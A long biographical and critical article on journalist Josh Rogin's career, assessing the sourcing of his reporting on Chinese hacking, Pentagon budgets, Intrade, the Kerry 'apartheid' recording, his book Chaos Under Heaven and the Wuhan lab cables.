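# Josh Rogin: career, reporting and writing on China and technology

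## Education and first reporting jobs, 2001 to 2009

Josh Rogin is an American journalist who covers foreign policy and national security, with a focus on Asia. He is lead global security analyst at WP Intelligence, the research and briefing service that The Washington Post launched in 2025 for business and policy subscribers. Before that, according to the McCain Institute's profile *Josh Rogin*, he wrote a column for the newspaper's Opinions section from 2016. It was part of Global Opinions, the Post's section for commentary on world affairs, and he often used it to break news from his own reporting as well as to argue a position.

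China's technology became one of his main subjects and led him to export controls, the government rules that ban or require a licence for the sale of certain goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers. It also led him to the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. His interest began before his column, and by February 2007 he was writing about Chinese hackers for a trade magazine on government computing.

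### Japan and the Pentagon press room

Rogin earned a bachelor's degree in international affairs from George Washington University in 2001 and also studied at Sophia University in Tokyo, according to VoterVoice's profile *Josh Rogin*. He told Politico in a December 2017 birthday interview that he then taught English in Japan before Asahi Shimbun, one of the country's largest daily newspapers, hired him as a news assistant and sent him to cover the Pentagon.

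Rogin learned the American defence beat at the Asahi Shimbun, working for readers in Tokyo. In his self-mocking account, he could be relied on to change the subject of any press conference to relations between the United States and Japan, and Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, often used him as a foil. After two years he hit what he called the "rice paper ceiling", a joke about how far a foreigner can rise at a Japanese company, and left for Federal Computer Week. A later employer gave his Asahi post the grander title of Pentagon staff reporter.

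### Federal Computer Week and the Chinese hackers

Federal Computer Week wrote for the officials and contractors who buy and run the US government's computer systems. Rogin covered defence there, his first technology beat.

On 12 February 2007, a senior official of the Naval Network Warfare Command (Netwarcom) briefed a group of reporters. Netwarcom, in Norfolk, Virginia, was the Navy's lead cyber agency. The official spoke on background, so reporters could use the official's words but not the official's name. Rogin reported on the briefing the next day in *Cyber officials* (2007).

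The official said Chinese attackers were far ahead of all others in volume of attacks. Netwarcom's staff were investigating hundreds of suspicious events a day, and he compared the contest to a "force-on-force engagement", a military term for two armies meeting in the field. The ranking is based on the official's word, since Rogin printed no count of attacks by country.

The official gave examples of the hackers' skill, saying they would plant a virus as a distraction and, while the Navy's monitors dealt with it, enter "slow and low" and hide in the system. They used familiar tools such as worms and Trojan horses in new ways, and coordinated attacks from several directions. They also sent Defense Department staff deceptive e-mails with malicious links. Rogin called this spear phishing and described it as mass e-mail, although the term normally means messages tailored to chosen recipients.

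The official's main example was the Naval War College. He blamed Chinese hackers for an intrusion in November 2006 that forced the college to shut down its e-mail and computer systems for several weeks. He said forensic analysis showed that they were after information on war games in development. The college was outside the Navy's main protected network and lacked the latest defences, which the official took as a sign that the hackers' strategy was to probe for weak points. The intrusion is weaker evidence that they were sophisticated, since breaking into a poorly defended college does not take much skill.

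Rogin reported that it was impossible to confirm the Chinese government's involvement, but the official found the attacks so deliberate that "it's hard to believe it's not government-driven". The official also said that the hackers behind Titan Rain, the Defense Department's name for a series of intrusions that began in 2003, were still active. Investigators had traced those intrusions to a team of researchers in Guangdong province. The official would not say whether the same people had broken into the Naval War College.

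Rogin cited two named generals in addition to the unnamed official. James Cartwright, head of Strategic Command, had called American cyber strategy dysfunctional in a speech the week before, because those running the offensive, defensive and reconnaissance efforts did not communicate with one another. Ronald Keys of Air Combat Command complained that policy kept the United States from pursuing threats based abroad, and said it might take a cyber version of the 2001 terrorist attacks to force a rethink. Both men were discussing American policy, and neither vouched for the claims about China in the remarks Rogin reported.

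The briefing was newsworthy because it showed that a senior officer or civilian in the Navy's cyber command was ready to tell a roomful of reporters that China was the main threat, and that the command was content to see this in print. Rogin's readers also had some protection against misquotation, because other journalists had heard the same words. But they could not judge how close the official was to the forensic work or hold him to his statements later. The official also had an institutional interest, since a large and skilled enemy helped the case for building up the military's cyber forces. Rogin noted in the same article that Netwarcom was moving from monitoring networks to full command and control, and that the Air Force was setting up its own cyber command. He quoted nobody from outside the American military and included no response from Beijing.

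"Government-driven" was an inference from "deliberate," and the Pentagon was more guarded in its own annual report to Congress on China's military power a year later. The department wrote that intrusions into its own and other networks during 2007 "appeared to originate in" China, but that it was unclear whether the Chinese government or military had conducted or endorsed them, according to *Chinese Cyberattacks Target US Think Tanks*, Waterman's (2008) report for the news agency UPI.

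The attacks could also have fallen somewhere between a state operation and a private one. TIME's *Enemies at the Firewall* described a group of eight young hackers whose leader China's official press had praised for his successes in military-sponsored hacking competitions. The magazine called the evidence of a coordinated military recruiting effort "mostly circumstantial". If such hackers carried out some of the attacks, the official could have been right about Chinese encouragement but wrong about a centrally commanded military campaign.

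The article reached well beyond the magazine's usual readers. Two days after it appeared, a blogger reprinted long extracts in the Washington Examiner's *China's Cyberwar on "Anything and Everything"* (2007), including its statement that Beijing's role was impossible to confirm. The computer-security press followed. SC Magazine's *Chinese hackers waging cyberwar on U.S.* opened with the claim, attributed to one "senior defense official", that Chinese hackers were waging war on the United States.

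### Congressional Quarterly and the defence budget

Rogin then moved to Congressional Quarterly (CQ), a Washington publisher that covers Congress for people who work in and around it. While there, he held two fellowships for working journalists, the Paul Miller Washington Reporting Fellowship for 2008 to 2009 and a 2009 military reporting fellowship at the Knight Center for Specialized Journalism. The National Press Foundation's *Paul Miller Washington Reporting Fellowship Spans 38 Years of Excellence* describes the Miller fellowship as a one-day-a-month course on reporting in the capital.

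In August 2009, Foreign Policy magazine announced in a staff memo that it had hired Rogin to take over The Cable, its blog on the making of US foreign policy. The memo is the best guide to what his peers valued in his work at CQ. The Washington Examiner's *Rogin Replaces Rozen at FP* (2009) printed the memo, in which the editors credited him with being "out front" on missile defence, the Pentagon's budget wars and the manipulation of an online prediction market. Employers have reason to praise new hires, but readers can check some of these claims against the stories themselves.

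A month before the 2008 presidential election, Rogin (2008) reported in *Pentagon Wants $450 Billion Increase Over Next Five Years* that Pentagon officials had prepared a spending estimate $450 billion above their published five-year plan and meant to release it shortly before President Bush left office. Spending for fiscal year 2010 would rise from $527 billion to $584 billion, not including the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Of the extra $57 billion, $30 billion would go to a loosely defined contingency fund and $14 billion to replacing, repairing and modernising equipment. Rogin did not account for the remaining $13 billion.

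His sources said the purpose was political. A new president normally inherits a baseline and appears to be cutting if he or she spends less. If the outgoing team raised the baseline, the next president would have to find the money or defend the "cut". One former senior budget official, whom Rogin did not name, called the estimate "a political document". Dov Zakheim, the Pentagon's top budget official from 2001 to 2004, agreed on the record. He also recalled that Congress had refused the Pentagon a similar contingency fund in 2001 and 2002 because members saw it as a slush fund.

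This sourcing was stronger than the Norfolk briefing, but incomplete. Several former officials supplied the figures. Zakheim had no part in the discussions, so he could vouch for the reasoning but not for the number. The Pentagon comptroller's office declined to comment, saying it was too early to discuss future budgets, and a White House budget office spokeswoman said her office had not yet received the Pentagon's figures. At least one of the former officials criticized the plan, complaining that nobody had given a strategic reason for the money.

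After the election, John Young, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that the department was leaving its successors a draft five-year budget "built to higher levels than" the previous year's, as Marina Malenic reported in the trade publication Defense Daily. His remark confirms that the plan existed and called for higher spending, but does not confirm the $450 billion figure.

Rogin was still covering the Pentagon in 2009, when the new administration was writing its first defence budget and Robert Gates, the defence secretary, had clamped down on leaks. In March, *Two Big Air Scoops* (2009), a post on the Defense Tech blog, credited Rogin with the news that the administration had decided to delay a new refuelling tanker by five years and drop the Next Generation Bomber. The post also described the frustration of other budget reporters.

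In July he reported, citing several congressional aides, that an internal Pentagon oversight board had found the F-35 fighter programme two years behind its public schedule. The Washington Examiner's *Now They Tell Us* (2009) pointed out that the story came in the same week that the Senate voted against the older F-22 fighter. Supporters of ending F-22 production had argued that the country could safely do so because the F-35 was on its way.

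Rogin wrote *Using North Korea to Make the Case for Missile Defense* (2009) six days after North Korea's nuclear test of 25 May, when the administration was cutting parts of the missile defence programme. The article covered both criticisms of the system and Republican plans for it. The crisis mattered to CQ's readers largely as an argument in a fight over appropriations.

### The Intrade story

The third item in Foreign Policy's memo had little to do with defence. It involved Intrade, an exchange incorporated in Ireland where members traded contracts on political events. Newman (2010) explains in *Manipulation in Political Prediction Markets* that if a contract pays $1 when a candidate wins and nothing when he loses, a price of 85 cents puts his chance of winning at about 85 per cent. Newspapers and bloggers quoted these prices much as they quoted polls, so a trader who could move the price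 might also change how the race looked.

On 24 September 2008, Intrade's price gave Barack Obama a 52.3 per cent chance of winning the presidential election, while the price on Betfair, a British exchange, implied 61.7 per cent. Traders could profit by buying Obama contracts on Intrade and selling them on Betfair, which ought to close such a gap quickly. Nate Silver, who ran the polling site FiveThirtyEight, drew attention to the gap that day. A week later, the economists Rothschild and Wolfers (2008) alleged manipulation in *Market Manipulation Muddies Election Outlook*, published in The Wall Street Journal. They argued that whoever was buying John McCain contracts had almost certainly lost money, because the prices fell back afterwards, and so probably had another motive, such as changing the public's view of the contest.

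Intrade's chief executive, John Delaney, responded in a statement on 16 October (Intrade, 2008). He confirmed that large, rapid orders had pushed McCain's price up by as much as 10 points and Obama's down by as much as 9, and that the trades came mainly from a single "institutional" member. He had spoken to those involved and was satisfied that they had acted in good faith, had broken none of the exchange's rules and were using the market to manage risk.

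Rogin's article, *Trader Drove Up Price of McCain 'Stock' in Online Market* (2008), followed within a day. It led with the single investor, who it said had put hundreds of thousands of dollars into the market over several weeks and had repeatedly lost money. Delaney's statement lacks these details. Rogin also asked whether the investor had ties to a campaign, but Delaney, citing privacy, would not answer. Wolfers told Rogin that the buyer was obviously someone who wanted good news for McCain.

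Rogin went further than his evidence when he wrote that the losses came from a strategy that "belies any financial motive". He also reported Delaney's explanation that the investor was hedging, which is a financial motive. A firm that expects to suffer from a McCain presidency can buy McCain contracts as insurance. It loses the price of the contracts if Obama wins, so the losses alone don't show whether the investor was hedging or manipulating the market.

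The timing of the trades is better evidence. A reader who commented under Delaney's statement suggested that a trader who wants a good price buys when the market is busy, because his orders then move the price least, while a trader who wants to move the price buys when it is quiet. Rothschild and Wolfers had observed heavy buying early in the morning and in periods of political calm, which counts against the hedging explanation. Delaney replied that institutional members care more than ordinary members about how long it takes to build up a position. That might explain why the firm bought quickly, but not why it bought early in the morning.

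By Newman's definition, manipulation requires intent to change the price, and only Intrade, which had a business reason to defend its market, knew who the trader was. Foreign Policy's editors nevertheless credited Rogin with "discovering" that someone was manipulating Intrade in McCain's favour. Silver, Rothschild and Wolfers had raised the suspicion weeks before his October story, and Intrade had investigated and identified a single buyer, while denying any wrongdoing. Rogin's contribution was to press the company about the money and a possible link to a campaign, though he got no answer about the link.

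## Foreign Policy, The Daily Beast and Bloomberg View, 2009 to 2016

### The Cable

Rogin took over The Cable, which Foreign Policy's editors called their website's "signature blog", on 14 September 2009. Laura Rozen had launched it earlier that year and broken a good deal of news there before Politico hired her away in August. In a staff memo that the Washington Examiner printed, the editors asked Rogin for original news and for new regular features on the people, institutions and ideas behind national security policy. They also told staff that the site was on course for a record of about five million page views in September.

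Two weeks later, Jeffrey Goldberg of The Atlantic disputed the accuracy of one of Rogin's reports. Goldberg had interviewed Michael Oren, Israel's ambassador to Washington, in front of a synagogue congregation on the afternoon of Yom Kippur. Rogin reported that Oren had said Israel must reserve the right to strike Iran first, and quoted him on the duty to launch a pre-emptive strike against anyone coming to harm your family. According to JTA's *Misquoting the Israeli ambassador on Yom Kippur* (2009), Goldberg objected that Oren had been quoting the Talmud to defend Israel's recent war in Gaza and had barely talked about Iran.

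Goldberg also asked how Rogin had got such long quotations, since Jewish law forbids writing and recording on Yom Kippur. Rogin answered that he had jotted down notes when he got home. Goldberg did not believe any journalist could reproduce 90 words accurately after one hearing. Foreign Policy posted a correction, which Goldberg called incomplete. Although the mistake had turned a defence of a past war into a threat of a new one, Rogin later described the correction as minor.

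### Chinese hackers and the National Security Agency

In January 2010, after news that China had hacked Google, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton called for "consequences" for such attacks. Rogin, who had written about Chinese hacking in 2007, returned to the subject in *The top 10 Chinese cyber attacks (that we know of)* (2010). He compiled the list mostly from press reports, statements by members of Congress and outside research.

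In one entry, Rogin wrote that targeted attacks from China in October 2006 forced the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to throw away all of its computers and paralysed it for more than a month. The bureau issues export licences, so the attacks disabled an office that helps decide what China may buy. Rogin pointed out this role but did not say what, if anything, the hackers took.

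He introduced the ten cases as attacks on the US government that others said the Chinese government had sponsored or endorsed. The evidence for this varies widely between cases. It is strongest for the 2008 presidential campaigns of Obama and John McCain. Senior campaign staff acknowledged that the Chinese government had contacted one campaign and mentioned information it could only have got from the theft. For the Naval War College, Rogin cited a professor who had told his students that the Chinese had brought down the system. For GhostNet, a spying operation that researchers in Toronto had found in more than 1,200 computer systems in 103 countries, he cited Chinese malware and attacks from Beijing, which help to locate the attackers but do not identify who gave the orders. GhostNet's victims were also mostly embassies, foreign ministries and Tibetan organisations, not the US government.

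The weakest of the ten cases on Rogin's list was the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. Rogin repeated National Journal's claim that intelligence officials had traced it to the Chinese army, but he put a question mark in the heading and noted that some analysts doubted the connection. GOOD's *China's Most Brazen Cyber Attacks* still included "perhaps causing the 2003 blackout" among its three examples when it recommended the list to readers.

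Rogin also overstated the strength of his earlier reporting. He wrote that he had revealed that "senior military officials" believed the Chinese government was supporting the hackers, but his 2007 article had relied on one unnamed official for that claim. He did, however, write that guilt was difficult to prove.

In July 2012 he reported for The Cable on a speech by General Keith Alexander, director of the National Security Agency, at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Alexander called cyber theft "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". *Cybercrime "Missile" Claims Largest Financial Losses in History* (Jelea, 2012) applied the phrase to the billions that victims spend each year on dealing with the damage. That money does not go to the thieves, so supporting Alexander's claim would require an estimate of what the stolen information was worth to them.

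A post on GlobalSecurity.org, *The greatest transfer of wealth in history*, countered that the economic collapse of 2008 was larger, having cut the worth of most Americans by 40 per cent. This comparison has a similar flaw, because a fall in house and share prices mostly destroys wealth rather than transferring it. Alexander had an interest in citing a large number, since he used the speech to call for better cyber security laws and more investment in training experts. Unlike the Navy official of 2007, he spoke publicly and under his own name.

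Rogin won the 2011 award for excellence in international reporting from InterAction, an alliance of American aid organisations, and was a finalist that year for the Livingston Award for young journalists, according to Roush (2014), in *Lake, Rogin hired by Bloomberg View*.

### The Daily Beast and Eli Lake

In May 2013 Rogin became a senior correspondent for The Daily Beast, a news website then owned by the same company as Newsweek. Within weeks, Foreign Policy attacked one of his articles without naming him. Adweek's *FP Takes Swipe at Just-Departed Josh Rogin* attributed the attack to a grudge. Foreign Policy had also just lost another reporter, and its editor-in-chief had announced that she was leaving, so there may have been some bad feeling, but the criticism could still have been fair.

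His best-known story of that autumn identified Jofi Joseph, a member of the National Security Council staff, as the author of an anonymous Twitter account. The story led to appearances on the morning programmes of NBC and ABC. Adweek's *Politico's Glenn Thrush Skips Credit for Daily Beast's Josh Rogin* reported that Rogin broke the story at 8:27 on a Tuesday evening, and criticised Politico, which published second, for not crediting him.

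Rogin often worked with Eli Lake, who had covered national security and intelligence for The Washington Times and had earlier reported for the New York Sun and UPI. HuffPost wrote that the two "routinely shared bylines". Rogin's own part in the joint work is hard to judge because readers cannot tell from a shared byline which of them spoke to whom.

The Daily Beast's author page for Rogin lists nine items from the end of his time there, dated 14 October to 4 November 2014. All nine concern Islamic State or the war in Syria, and none is about China. Two are under Lake's name. One is about Pentagon commanders' complaints that the White House was micromanaging the war against Islamic State, and the other is about Turkey's agreement to let the United States fly drones over Syria from its territory.

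### The Kerry recording

On 25 April 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry addressed about 200 people in a Washington hotel at a meeting of the Trilateral Commission, a private group founded in the early 1970s that promotes dialogue between North America, Europe and Japan. His attempt to broker peace between Israel and the Palestinians was close to collapse, four days before the deadline he had set.

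*Damn Right I Taped Kerry's 'Apartheid' Talk* (2014), which Rogin published in The Daily Beast a week later, describes how he got into the room. The State Department had listed the speech as "closed press" and had not given the location, but a source tipped him off that morning. He took a taxi to the hotel and chatted in the hallway with a journalist who belonged to the Commission, without mentioning that he had no invitation. At about 2:30 he walked in with the invited guests, exchanging nods with the staff member at the door, and nobody asked who he was. He sat in a corner, opened his laptop and placed his recorder on his lap, "in plain sight".

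Kerry told the meeting that Israelis and Palestinians needed two states. He said a single state would end up either as "an apartheid state with second-class citizens" or as a state that could no longer be Jewish. He was warning about the future, not describing Israel as it was. Rogin made that clear in the headline and first sentence of his Daily Beast article, *Kerry Warns Israel Could Become ‘An Apartheid State’*, published on Sunday. He quoted the passage at length, included the State Department's defence of it, and reported that Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, had used very similar language in 2010. After the complaint about Oren, it matters that Rogin had a tape this time and represented Kerry's meaning fairly.

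Even so, Eric Cantor, the Republican leader in the House, said Kerry should apologise, and Senator Ted Cruz called for his resignation, according to CBS News' *John Kerry walks back apartheid comments and slams critics*. In a statement on Monday evening, *John Kerry On Support for Israel* (2014), Kerry denied ever having said that Israel was an apartheid state, which was consistent with the recording. He added, "if I could rewind the tape, I would have chosen a different word".

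The next day, a reporter at the State Department's *Daily Press Briefing* (2014) pointed out that many broadcasters had treated the statement as an apology. Asked repeatedly whether it was one, Kerry's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, would say only that he would have used a word other than "apartheid". She added that he still believed what he had said about the dangers of a single state.

On Monday Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor and the Commission's North American chairman, wrote to Kerry that Rogin had "somehow sneaked into the meeting room" and had apparently recorded the session. Rogin's articles did not make this clear. In his first story, which he finished in the room on Friday, he cited "an attendee" as the source of Kerry's remarks. On Sunday and Tuesday he cited a recording "obtained by The Daily Beast".

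When reporters asked Rogin on Tuesday whether he had made the recording, he refused to discuss his sources. HuffPost's *Daily Beast Editor Defends Reporting John Kerry 'Apartheid' Remark* (2014) reported that he gave the same answer on MSNBC. The Daily Beast's *How We Obtained Kerry's 'Apartheid' Tape* (2014) noted that he also declined to explain on CNN where the recording came from. In an article that Poynter (2014) dates to Friday 2 May, he admitted making the tape himself, writing "Damn right I did".

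Nye accused Rogin of breaking the meeting's rules. He said that nobody could use anything from the room without the speaker's permission, and that Rogin had "undoubtedly" heard him repeat this before Kerry spoke. He told HuffPost that the meeting was under "Chatham House rules", which are normally looser and let people use what they hear if they do not identify the speaker. Rogin named Kerry, so he would have broken either set of rules if it applied to him.

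Rogin replied that the off-the-record rule did not apply to him. "Off the record" is an agreement not to publish what is said, and he had not agreed to it. His editor, Noah Shachtman, said that "a journalist can't be bound by ground rules to which he didn't agree". Even Politico's Dylan Byers, who called Rogin a "repeat offender", accepted that the guests' promise did not bind an uninvited reporter.

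Rogin has the better argument on this point. Nye could bind his members and guests, but a listener who stays silent after an announcement has not thereby agreed to its terms. The public also had a strong interest in Kerry's remarks, because he was a serving official describing American policy to influential people from several countries. The Commission had invited journalists, including the columnists David Brooks and David Ignatius, but any who attended as guests would have had to keep the remarks private.

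His claim to have followed the rules "meticulously" is harder to accept. By his own account, a reporter in his position must not misrepresent himself or try to hide a recorder. Rogin did not lie at the door, but the staff member let him pass because he behaved like a guest, and he knew from the State Department's schedule that the press was not welcome. That counts as misrepresentation if the term includes knowingly leaving a false impression uncorrected, but not if it covers only false statements. HuffPost defended him on the condition that he had not misrepresented himself, before he had described how he got in.

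The attributions are the weakest part of Rogin's case. "An attendee" was literally true, and he said he switched to citing a recording once he had listened to it at home. This explains the timing of the change but not the word "obtained", which most readers would take to mean that someone else had made the tape and given it to him. He argued that reporters should never reveal how they get their stories. That principle exists largely to protect other people, and he could have said he was in the room without naming the source who tipped him off. Byers agreed that the taping was not wrong but wondered why Rogin had taken so long to admit it.

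Byers based the "repeat offender" label on the Yom Kippur article, which was a poor comparison with the 2014 case. The serious complaint in 2009 was that Rogin had misquoted Oren, while in 2014 nobody seriously disputed the words he quoted. Rogin's own summary of the 2009 episode was also inadequate, because it said Goldberg had accused him of "being a bad Jew" but omitted the complaint that he had presented Oren's remark about Gaza as a remark about Iran.

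### Bloomberg View and CNN

Rogin and Lake left The Daily Beast together in the autumn of 2014. On 17 November they joined Bloomberg View, Bloomberg's opinion and analysis site, as columnists on national security and international affairs. David Shipley, who ran the site, praised their "mix of clear-eyed reporting and authoritative analysis", according to Roush.

Rogin began writing reported columns, which combine opinion with the writer's own reporting. He could keep the same officials as sources while also saying what he thought of their policies. Readers of such columns have to separate what the writer has found out from what he wants to happen, often within one paragraph. Rogin continued to write reported columns when he moved to The Washington Post in 2016.

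Rogin was also a political analyst for CNN, though the dates of that job are uncertain. He had appeared on the network as a guest while still at The Daily Beast. In February 2014 he discussed his report on Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier held by the Taliban, in The Daily Beast's *On Rescuing America's Only P.O.W* (2014). He returned in August to discuss arming Syrian rebels in the clip *Should President Obama Have Armed Moderate Syrian Rebels?* (2014). That day's rundown for CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2014) listed a segment on Obama and Syria under The Daily Beast's name, which suggests that Rogin appeared as a visiting reporter.

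Rogin probably became a political analyst for CNN between October 2014 and April 2016. The October 2014 announcement of his move to Bloomberg View listed his previous employers without mentioning CNN, and newspapers were calling him a CNN analyst by April 2016. The Washington Institute's biography, from his Bloomberg years, also calls him a political analyst with the network.

Rogin's role at CNN has probably ended. A biography on the SALT conference website, written after his book came out in March 2021, lists CNN, but biographies from 2025 and 2026 do not. Some online profiles, including The Daily Beast's author page, still describe the role as current. They are poor evidence because they also call him a Washington Post columnist, a job he has since left for WP Intelligence.

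## The Washington Post column and the book on Trump and Xi, 2016 to 2021

### Global Opinions

In May 2016 The Washington Post announced that it was hiring Rogin to anchor "a heavily-reported opinion blog focusing on diplomacy and foreign affairs" (Roush, 2016, *Bloomberg columnist Rogin joins Washington Post*). In other words, the Post wanted reported columns like those he had been writing at Bloomberg View. American newspapers usually put news and opinion under separate editors, so a scoop in the opinion section carries the newspaper's name even though the newsroom has not vetted it. This became important four years later, when Rogin wrote about a laboratory in Wuhan.

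The blog belonged to Global Opinions, a new section under the Pulitzer Prize-winning columnist Anne Applebaum. The Post planned to recruit columnists from the world's major regions, starting with Europe. Fred Hiatt, the editorial page editor, said the section would cover how other countries saw American policy and "how U.S. policymakers view the international landscape". Rogin's sources suited him to the second subject. MediaPost's *'WaPo' Launches Arabic-Language Opinion Page* reported that the section later published translated commentary on a page for Arabic speakers, so Rogin, who wrote mainly about Washington, was a slightly odd fit.

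### Phone networks and pension funds

Donald Trump won the presidency six months after the Post hired Rogin. Over the next four years, American officials who had argued about China's tariffs and warships also began arguing about its phone networks, surveillance cameras and share listings. According to his biography on the website of the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, Rogin's columns and book are about the growing overlap between national security and business.

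The loudest of these arguments was over Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. On 24 April 2019 the White House learned that Britain would let the company help build its next-generation mobile network, 5G. CNAS's *Going it Alone* (2025) describes the dismay there. Trump's officials expected 5G to connect everything from refrigerators to autonomous weapons, and believed that China would gain an enormous advantage if the network was built on Huawei's technology.

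Three weeks later the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. At the end of June, after meeting China's leader Xi Jinping in Osaka, Trump said American companies could go on selling to Huawei. His security officials regarded the company as a danger, while he was also using it to bargain. Britain reversed its position in July 2020, after Washington tightened the limits on Huawei's supply of chips.

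Many Americans save for retirement through funds that track an index, a published list of shares. When an index provider adds Chinese companies, the funds automatically buy their shares. Some indexes included Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in October 2019 for its part in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. American savers were therefore helping to finance a company that American manufacturers could not freely sell to.

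Export controls do not cover the purchase of shares, so they could not close this gap. In May 2020, under pressure from the White House, the board of the federal employees' retirement plan shelved a move to an index that included Chinese companies. That November, Trump banned Americans from investing in companies that the Pentagon had linked to China's military.

### The factions in *Chaos Under Heaven*

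Rogin's first book, *Chaos Under Heaven: Trump, Xi, and the Battle for the Twenty-First Century*, came out on 9 March 2021, seven weeks after Trump left office. He argues that Trump was right to confront China over trade and national security but that the people around him were too divided to do it well, according to the Publishers Weekly review. For about forty years, American governments had traded with China and accommodated it, partly in the hope that it would become more liberal. The Kirkus review summarises Rogin's evidence that this policy had failed, because China had not become more liberal and the Chinese Communist Party was instead gaining influence in American universities, Silicon Valley and Wall Street.

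Rogin describes an administration split between "pro-business players" and hawks. Steven Mnuchin, the treasury secretary, was the most important of the pro-business players and guided Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law. The hawks included the trade adviser Peter Navarro, Vice President Mike Pence and Mike Pompeo, secretary of state from 2018. Kirkus's account of the book is most favorable to Matt Pottinger, the senior director for Asia on the National Security Council, who managed to write an intelligible China policy and was one of the few officials to stay for nearly the whole term.

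Rogin also mocked people whose position on China was close to his own. He writes that it took "real nerve" for Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, to lead a populist movement against China after a career at Goldman Sachs. After Goldman, Bannon had worked for a Hong Kong start-up that used cheap Chinese labour to collect virtual goods in computer games, which it sold for real money.

The book draws on close access to the participants. A review collected by Book Marks singles out a scene from December 2016, before Trump took office. Yang Jiechi, a senior Chinese official, lectured Trump's team for at least two hours on his government's grievances and demands.

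According to Kirkus's summary, the hawks had overruled the pro-business faction by 2018, which led to tariffs and a trade war. That is a fair description of trade policy, but the hawks lost that year on ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecoms equipment.

ZTE had admitted in 2017 to breaking American export law by shipping equipment to Iran, and had promised to discipline the employees responsible. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that the company had paid many of them bonuses and lied about it. The department barred American firms from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips, and within weeks it announced it had stopped its main operations.

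On 13 May Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business because "too many jobs in China" had been lost. In June the Commerce Department agreed to lift the ban. In return ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American compliance monitors. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped that measure from the final defence bill and instead limited the government's purchases from ZTE and Huawei.

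Trump made this decision and announced it himself, though Mnuchin's side had reason to be pleased. It fits the contrast Publishers Weekly finds in the book between Trump's public hostility to China and his efforts to befriend its leader. The decision also harmed later policy. The ban had shown that Washington could halt a large Chinese company by cutting off its components, a power it used far more widely in its controls on advanced chips from 2022. By lifting the ban at Xi's request, Trump suggested that China could bargain its way out of a penalty for breaking the law.

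### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers liked the book. In The Wall Street Journal, Dan Blumenthal, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, called it "superbly researched" and its material on the origins of the coronavirus "darkly fascinating", according to the extracts in Prince Books' *Chaos Under Heaven*. The Guardian's reviewer found it fast-moving and well written, and concluded from it that tension between the United States and China would probably last. Kirkus called it "an exhaustive study", though it left open whether the Biden administration could be steadier.

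The New York Journal of Books review of *Chaos Under Heaven* said there was "probably no better book" for understanding the difficulties the United States had dealing with Communist China. The reviewer also noted that Rogin wrongly credited the diplomat George Kennan with a Harvard doctorate, and wanted more about chaos in China alongside the chaos in Washington.

The most substantial criticism in Book Marks' collection is that the book is "rather ahistoric". The reviewer admired the account of infighting but thought the close focus on Trump left out too much of what came before him. This matters for Rogin's argument because, if engagement with China failed, readers need to know what earlier presidents expected from it, what they got, and what they might have done instead. Officials who served under Trump can describe a quarrel in the Oval Office, but they are not the best witnesses to the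 policies of the 1990s, which many of them had an interest in portraying as naive.

A blogger who reviewed *Chaos Under Heaven* on the personal blog Turn and Work recommended it as a companion to *Chip War*, Chris Miller's history of the semiconductor industry. The blogger valued Rogin's account of how national security conflicts with corporate profit.

### The Wuhan cables

The book's final chapter reaches the outbreak of the coronavirus, according to the Washington Examiner's *China's predictable chaos*. Rogin had already published his most disputed column on that subject, *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab* (Rogin, 2020), on 14 April 2020. He reported that American diplomats had visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology several times two years before the pandemic and then sent Washington two cables. He described the cables as warnings about "inadequate safety"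 at a laboratory conducting "risky studies" on bat coronaviruses.

The institute had recently opened China's first laboratory at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment. Rogin had obtained the first cable, dated 19 January 2018, and quoted two passages. In one, the institute's scientists reported a serious shortage of trained staff to run the new laboratory safely. In the other, the diplomats described research showing that some bat coronaviruses could attach to ACE2, the receptor through which the SARS virus enters human cells. According to Rogin's paraphrase, the diplomats also warned that the institute's work on these viruses "represented a risk of a new SARS-like pandemic".

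Rogin argued that the virus could be natural and still have escaped from a laboratory that was studying it, but he did not claim that it had. He wrote that conclusive proof had yet to emerge, that there was no evidence anyone had engineered the virus, and that scientists largely agreed it came from animals. He asked the Chinese government to answer questions about the institute and a second laboratory in Wuhan.

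The unnamed officials he quoted were much less careful. One called the cable "a warning shot". A senior administration official told him that the case for a leak was "packed with bullet points" and that there was "almost nothing on the other side", although Rogin had just reported that the intelligence agencies had no evidence to confirm a leak. The only outside expert he quoted, Xiao Qiang of the School of Information at the University of California at Berkeley, was not a virologist.

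Columbia Journalism Review wrote the next day that the piece had run in an opinion section "but contained bombshell new reporting". Prominent liberal commentators shared it with alarm, and Senator Ted Cruz called it a "DAMN big deal". Two months earlier, news organisations had accused Senator Tom Cotton of spreading a conspiracy theory for suggesting that the virus might have come from a laboratory. Other mainstream journalists had begun to take the possibility of a laboratory accident seriously before Rogin did, but the magazine judged that his column brought the idea further into the mainstream.

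Readers could not check Rogin's description of the document because he declined to publish it in full, whereas in 2014 he had quoted the disputed passage of the Kerry recording at length. The Post sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and in July 2020 the State Department released both cables with parts blacked out, as CNN (2020) reported.

The first cable, the U.S. Embassy in Beijing's *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018), is calmer than the column. It calls the laboratory "state-of-the-art". Its summary cites unclear government rules and a shortage of the staff "required to safely operate" the laboratory as reasons for its limited productivity. Much of the cable is about delays. For example, the institute had permission to study Ebola, but the government would not let it import the virus. The diplomats suggested that a partnership with the University of Texas might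 ease the staff shortage over time, and reported that the institute wanted more help from abroad.

The diplomats described the coronavirus research under a heading about what the institute's researchers had discovered "despite limitations". They wrote that SARS-like viruses could pass from bats to people, and concluded that scientists needed to keep monitoring bats and the places where animals and humans meet. The danger they described came from viruses in nature. Rogin quoted the passage accurately but summarized it as a warning about the laboratory's own work.

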